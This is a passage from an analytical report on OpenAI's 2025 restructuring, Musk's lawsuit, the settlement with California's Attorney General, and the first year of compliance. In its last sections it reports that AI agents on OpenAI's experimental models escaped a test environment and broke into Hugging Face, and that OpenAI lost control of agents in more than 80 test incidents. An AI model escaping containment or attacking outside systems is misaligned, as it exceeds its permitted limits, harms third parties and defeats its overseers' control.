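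The claim most relevant to the coalition was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given the money for a nonprofit purpose and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had abandoned that purpose for profit. OpenAI's lawyers said that his donations had carried no conditions. On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She wrote that whether a charitable trust had been created "remains a toss-up" and noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). However, she offered an early trial because of "the public interest at stake" (Fortune, 2025).

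Her doubt about the trust was probably a bigger problem for Musk than for the coalition, because Musk had to show that his particular gifts created a trust. The coalition relied on OpenAI's charter and on the general rule of charitable trust, which does not depend on what any donor was promised. Weissman had cited a 1953 California Supreme Court decision for that rule.

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also asked Bonta's office for relator status, which is the Attorney General's permission for a private person to sue on the state's behalf. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, refused on April 14, 2025, five days after the coalition's petition. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), she did not think the request served Californians' overall interest, and it appeared to her that Musk "seeks the charitable assets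 for his own use", whereas a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome. Her suspicion was reasonable, because Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for those assets two months earlier. OpenAI's lawyers sent the federal court a copy of the decision on April 15, in OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. He added that a coalition of labor and charitable organizations, along with former OpenAI employees, had joined Musk in opposing the restructuring, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He almost certainly meant EyesOnOpenAI. The coalition had not joined Musk's case, and the remedy it sought would have given him nothing. It had asked Bonta to bring his own suit, which avoided having a plaintiff with a personal stake.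 Musk's lawyers asked for reconsideration, but Noble answered that there was "no statutory basis" for it, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

Both sides returned to Musk's motives shortly before the trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that on April 6, 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, asked the attorneys general of both states to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". That month Musk asked the court to award any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit and to remove Altman from its board. Giving up the damages partly met Noble's objection, but it came a year too late.

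Testimony began in Oakland on April 28. Gonzalez Rogers had refused to divide the trial into stages and had left the jury to decide whether Musk had filed each claim in time (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). The jurors therefore heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's whole history, some of which the coalition later used. On May 18, they took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely (Fortune, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

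OpenAI won the case, but the court did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Steven Molo, Musk's trial lawyer, made the same point to the Daily Journal and said he believed he would have won on the merits. He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, though Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle to win there. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. The appeal would most likely be about whether Musk sued in time, so even if he won, a ruling on the trust itself could be a long way off.

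The verdict almost certainly does not bind the state. A judgment normally binds only the parties and those they represent, and Bonta's office had expressly refused to let Musk represent California. The jury's finding also concerned how long Musk had waited, which has little bearing on whether the Attorney General would be too late. Bonta's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI is probably a bigger obstacle to a suit by the state. For the coalition, the verdict mainly meant that the Attorney General remained the most realistic route to a ruling on the trust.

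### Subpoenas to the critics

OpenAI countersued Musk on April 9, 2025, the day the coalition filed its petition. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a series of attacks, "culminating most recently in the fake takeover bid", and asked the court to stop them. Parties to a federal lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders, and OpenAI used this power to look for links between its nonprofit critics and Musk.

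In early August OpenAI served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with two subpoenas. According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), one was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally. Calvin was a lead author of *Not for Private Gain* and had just helped organize the open letter. The subpoenas drew little attention until October, when he described them on X and accused OpenAI of intimidation.

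By October 20, at least seven nonprofits had said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They included Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Ekō. The Midas Project had also received one. OpenAI had subpoenaed groups from all three sides of the August letter: Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, the foundation most closely associated with EyesOnOpenAI. The Verge did not list Public Citizen, which had openly used Musk's complaint as evidence, among the recipients.

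In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded the groups or was involved with them. It asked Encode for documents about any role he had played in founding the group, according to San Francisco Standard reporting that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #15*. Some of the demands had a much less obvious connection to Musk. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others.

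Kwon defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of the litigation. The Decoder reported that he said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that having a sheriff deliver the papers was standard. Encode had also campaigned for SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill, saying it had only submitted comments about harmonizing it with other standards.

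Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, gave a broader reason. According to The Decoder, she accused the groups of evading questions about "who is really funding them" and said their backers might own stakes worth billions of dollars in OpenAI's competitors. Encode answered that OpenAI could not believe its critics simply cared about the issue.

OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, Musk's own lawyer had presented the coalition as an ally, and the coalition had used Musk's bid to set its minimum valuation. It is also fair to ask who funds EyesOnOpenAI, which the coalition has not made very clear. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money and contacts without demanding a group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Those requests went well beyond what it needed to test its theory about Musk, and answering them is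 expensive for a small organization. The Verge also reported that insurers had refused coverage. The San Francisco Foundation had another reason to feel pressured, because Bonta was still considering the petition it had helped to bring.

OpenAI's demands were broad enough that they could have intimidated people, though none of this proves that OpenAI meant to. Some of its current and former employees publicly criticized its tactics.

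The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the subpoenas to the nonprofits, but it did limit a related part of OpenAI's investigation. A court filing had shown that Musk approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for help financing the bid, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*. OpenAI wanted more documents about this, but on August 29 a magistrate judge ruled that further requests about the bid and Meta's possible role would have to wait, according to Koenig (2025) in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

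OpenAI has not made public any evidence that Musk funded the San Francisco Foundation, EyesOnOpenAI, Encode or The Midas Project.

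## The October 2025 settlement and its first year

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a six-page memorandum of understanding (MOU) on October 27, 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025), and OpenAI carried out the recapitalization the next day. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in it. In the MOU, OpenAI made commitments about how it would govern the new company, and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization. He did not require OpenAI to transfer any assets to an independent charity, which the coalition had requested in April, and the MOU does not state a value for the nonprofit's assets.

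### The terms

The Foundation controls the PBC through special Class N shares. Under paragraph 2, as long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the shares up. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing the PBC's mission, selling material assets and issuing other stock that could vote on directors.

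The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with other investors, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out. A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The risk that they overrule the Foundation is small for now, because it holds 26 percent of the stock and they would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes.

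The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. In October 2025 every Foundation director but one also sat on the PBC's board, so the people with the power to fire the PBC's directors were mostly those same directors. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

The PBC's directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on most matters, but paragraph 8 requires them to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. Paragraphs 9 to 11 keep the Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation and give it a contractual right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. The committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all PBC board meetings but may not be a PBC director.

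These powers are substantial on paper, but their limits are unclear. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security decision, and it has not published the September 2024 board resolution that gives the committee its authority. The mission-only rule also does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta cannot veto these changes under the MOU, but he would have time to go to court. He may also hire experts to review them at the Foundation's expense.

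Under paragraph 22, Bonta relied on OpenAI's information and representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no facts material to his review and its information did not become outdated. In paragraph 28, he stated that he was relying solely on what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved all his rights. It is surprising that a regulator accepted the fairness of such a large transaction on this basis, though the wording protects him if OpenAI misled him.

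Delaware looked at the price more independently. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On October 28, 2025, she issued a statement of no objection with conditions almost identical to California's. She secured the same control over the PBC's board and safety powers, a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and access for the nonprofit to the PBC's research, technology and staff. Only Bonta secured commitments to stay in California. Jennings said she had worked to make sure the nonprofit was treated fairly, but she did not include Moelis's findings in her announcement.

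### What the Foundation received

CalMatters reported at the time that the Foundation received about 26 percent of the PBC, a stake worth $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's stock rises at least tenfold in value within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

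| Date | Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | Press reports of the stake under discussion |
| April 2025 | At least $97.4 billion | The coalition's minimum for all the charitable assets, including control |
| October 2025 | About $130 billion | The Foundation's 26 percent stake |
| End of 2025 | $167 billion | The Foundation's equity and share rights |
| May 2026 | At least $180 billion | The coalition's estimate of the nonprofit's assets |
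| September 2026 | Close to $200 billion | Not For Private Gain's figure for the equity stake |

The Foundation's stake was worth a third more than the coalition's minimum of $97.4 billion. The Foundation also kept control of the company, the value of which the petitioners had included in their figure. The shares alone exceeded the minimum because OpenAI's valuation had risen since April, when investors valued the company at $300 billion. At that price, a 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion, and control would have had to be worth about $19 billion to reach the minimum, which is plausible for a company of that size.

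It is harder to say whether 26 percent was a fair exchange. The nonprofit had reportedly held only about 2 percent of the equity before, but it had been entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. The new stake is much better than the old one if OpenAI does moderately well, but the profits above the caps could have been worth far more if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. The warrant offsets some of this loss, but it pays nothing until the company is worth roughly $5 trillion, assuming it issues no new shares. Not For Private Gain wrote that the public could not fully assess the exchange without the terms of the warrant and the existing caps. The group also worried that the warrant gave the Foundation a financial reason to favor speed over caution.

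The public therefore has a price for the shares but no appraisal of what the nonprofit gave up for them. This is the strongest part of the coalition's complaint about value, and the rise in the Foundation's wealth since October 2025 does not resolve it.

### Verdicts on the deal

Bonta defended the outcome in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He said a "robust investigation" over a year and a half and extensive negotiations had produced concessions that would reserve charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and keep OpenAI in California. He also said his office would watch OpenAI closely. According to OpenAI, the Foundation's shares and warrant would make it the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

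The coalition thought the Foundation was still not independent. Aguilar asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Other critics told CalMatters that the nonprofit controlled the company only in name and that the company could end up in charge in many ways. The Chronicle also reported that the Foundation, despite its name, is not legally a private foundation and so does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

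Not For Private Gain was more positive. In November 2025 the group called the result a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business. It still considered the result contrary to the charitable mission, and it most regretted the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's license had previously excluded that technology, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialize it.

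Bonta secured a weaker version of the nonprofit control that *Not for Private Gain* had called for. His only step toward the separate charity that the coalition wanted was to secure one additional director.

### The coalition's letters in May 2026

On May 6, 2026, before the verdict in Musk's lawsuit, the coalition used new material from the trial to ask Bonta to revisit the agreement. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO), so that the nonprofit would get what it was owed. It also asked him to review whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the MOU protected against conflicts of interest. These requests were more modest than the coalition's April 2025 petition, in which it had asked Bonta to direct OpenAI to transfer the value of the assets to independent charities.

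The coalition pointed to evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures by how much they themselves stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, and questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. In the Economic Security Project's release, Aguilar said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" while seeking Bonta's approval.

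This accusation matters because of paragraphs 22 and 28. If OpenAI left out material facts, it did not meet a condition of Bonta's promise, and he could argue that he was free to object. But the coalition would have to show that a particular fact existed in October 2025, that it was material, and that Bonta's office did not have it. An embarrassing trial exhibit does not prove this, since his investigators may have already seen it.

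It is also unclear what Bonta could do about it now that the transaction has closed. The MOU has no procedure for undoing the deal, and neither side can terminate the agreement alone. He would probably have to take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, as both sides agreed. The threat of a court case may help the coalition more than an actual case, because OpenAI would not want a dispute over who owns its shares just before selling them to the public.

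Later in May, the week after the jury rejected Musk's claims, the coalition sent Bonta another letter, this time about OpenAI's contract to buy computing infrastructure from the chip company Cerebras Systems. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras listed Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing and argued that OpenAI should have followed the approval procedure in section 5233 of the Corporations Code. It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, compel OpenAI to produce documents, and find out whether the company had withheld details from his office.

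Altman's and D'Angelo's holdings matter most because both are directors, while Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. Owning shares in a supplier does not make a contract unfair, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to want the chips. Section 5233 covers a charity's own transactions, and the buyer was presumably the for-profit arm, so the coalition would have to persuade Bonta that the rule extends to a company the charity controls. The contract's timing is more interesting because, according to the coalition, OpenAI signed it about two months after the MOU. If negotiations had already started in October, OpenAI arguably should have told Bonta about them.

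Bonta does not appear to have answered either letter publicly. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that his office had confirmed, in response to a public records request, that it was investigating OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation was about.

### The appeal to investors

Aguilar and Bracy's article appeared in Fortune on July 22, 2026, after OpenAI had filed its first IPO paperwork. The coalition had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its structure. Aguilar and Bracy wrote that many investors would be surprised to learn that a charity controlled the company. The Foundation chooses the board through its Class N shares, which are separate from its ordinary stock, so it could sell its whole 26 percent stake and keep that power. They also warned that a court or regulator could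 later require OpenAI to give the Foundation more equity.

That warning depends on their claim that no independent appraiser had confirmed the Foundation received fair value. The claim is not quite right, because Jennings had hired Moelis to analyze the transaction. It would have been more defensible to say that nobody had published such a confirmation.

The coalition's claim to investors that the Foundation's control was strong enough to hurt them is also in some tension with its earlier argument to Bonta that the Foundation was too closely tied to the company to control it. Both can be true if the current directors rarely use their powers but a future board, or a court, might. The appeal to the SEC was still clever, since investors' worries could put pressure on OpenAI that a charity regulator could not. But the SEC protects investors, and the disclosure the coalition asked for would not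 by itself bring the Foundation more money or independence.

### The first year of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. The group rated five as met and eight as presumably met, the latter often because OpenAI had published too little for outsiders to check. It considered three potentially breached: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. OpenAI had not yet published the annual mission report that the MOU requires.

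The best evidence that the safety powers are real is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony at the same trial. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had a chief executive or any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

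In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain took this as a reason to doubt the committee's oversight and the company's priorities. Those doubts are reasonable, but whether OpenAI broke the MOU depends on what its directors knew and considered. OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard of earlier warning signs.

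The Foundation's board also changed that summer. In July OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board only. Of the 11 directors, only Christiano and Kolter serve solely on that board, so OpenAI met paragraph 14's requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

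The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website published in October 2026, dismissed this as "the bare minimum" done "at the last minute". The coalition almost certainly produced the site, because its writers refer to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own. The first criticism is fair, since nine directors still have duties to both organizations. The complaint about timing is weaker. An experienced safety researcher is also a more useful choice than the MOU required, and *Not For Private Gain* had asked in 2025 for a new director with this kind of expertise.

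The report card gives more detail on conflicts of interest. It puts the Cerebras contract at $20 billion and reports that Altman has over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He owns about $1.7 billion of Helion Energy, a fusion company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's dealings before the IPO, and a House committee has opened an investigation. None of this proves wrongdoing, but it makes the coalition's request for a governance review easier to justify than it was in 2025.

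The report card was less careful about safety, stating that OpenAI had removed it from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring. Paragraph 3 of the MOU required the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation to stay the same, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it afterwards. The report card probably refers to a shorter mission statement that OpenAI uses elsewhere.

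### California's suit of November 2026

In September, Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On November 16, 2026, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

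California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two legal grounds on its first page: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The suit is not about charity law, and the complaint's opening pages mention neither the MOU nor a charitable trust.

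They could have tried to use the MOU, since they accuse OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to what paragraph 8 forbids. But under that paragraph they would probably have had to prove what the PBC's directors considered in making particular decisions, which is harder than showing that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading. The MOU does not bar the suit, because under paragraph 23 both sides kept their rights in any other litigation.

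The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The accusation concerns a different inquiry, but it gives some indirect support to the coalition's suspicion that OpenAI was not open with Bonta in 2025.

Bonta wants the court to make the defendants change OpenAI's practices, return improperly obtained money, give up related profits, and each pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents as violations, each defendant would owe about $200,000, but it could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. Anything the Foundation had to pay would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

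OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

EyesOnOpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the suit. Its members had criticized OpenAI over the same attack in October, but Bonta could win this case without valuing the Foundation's assets or changing who sits on its board.
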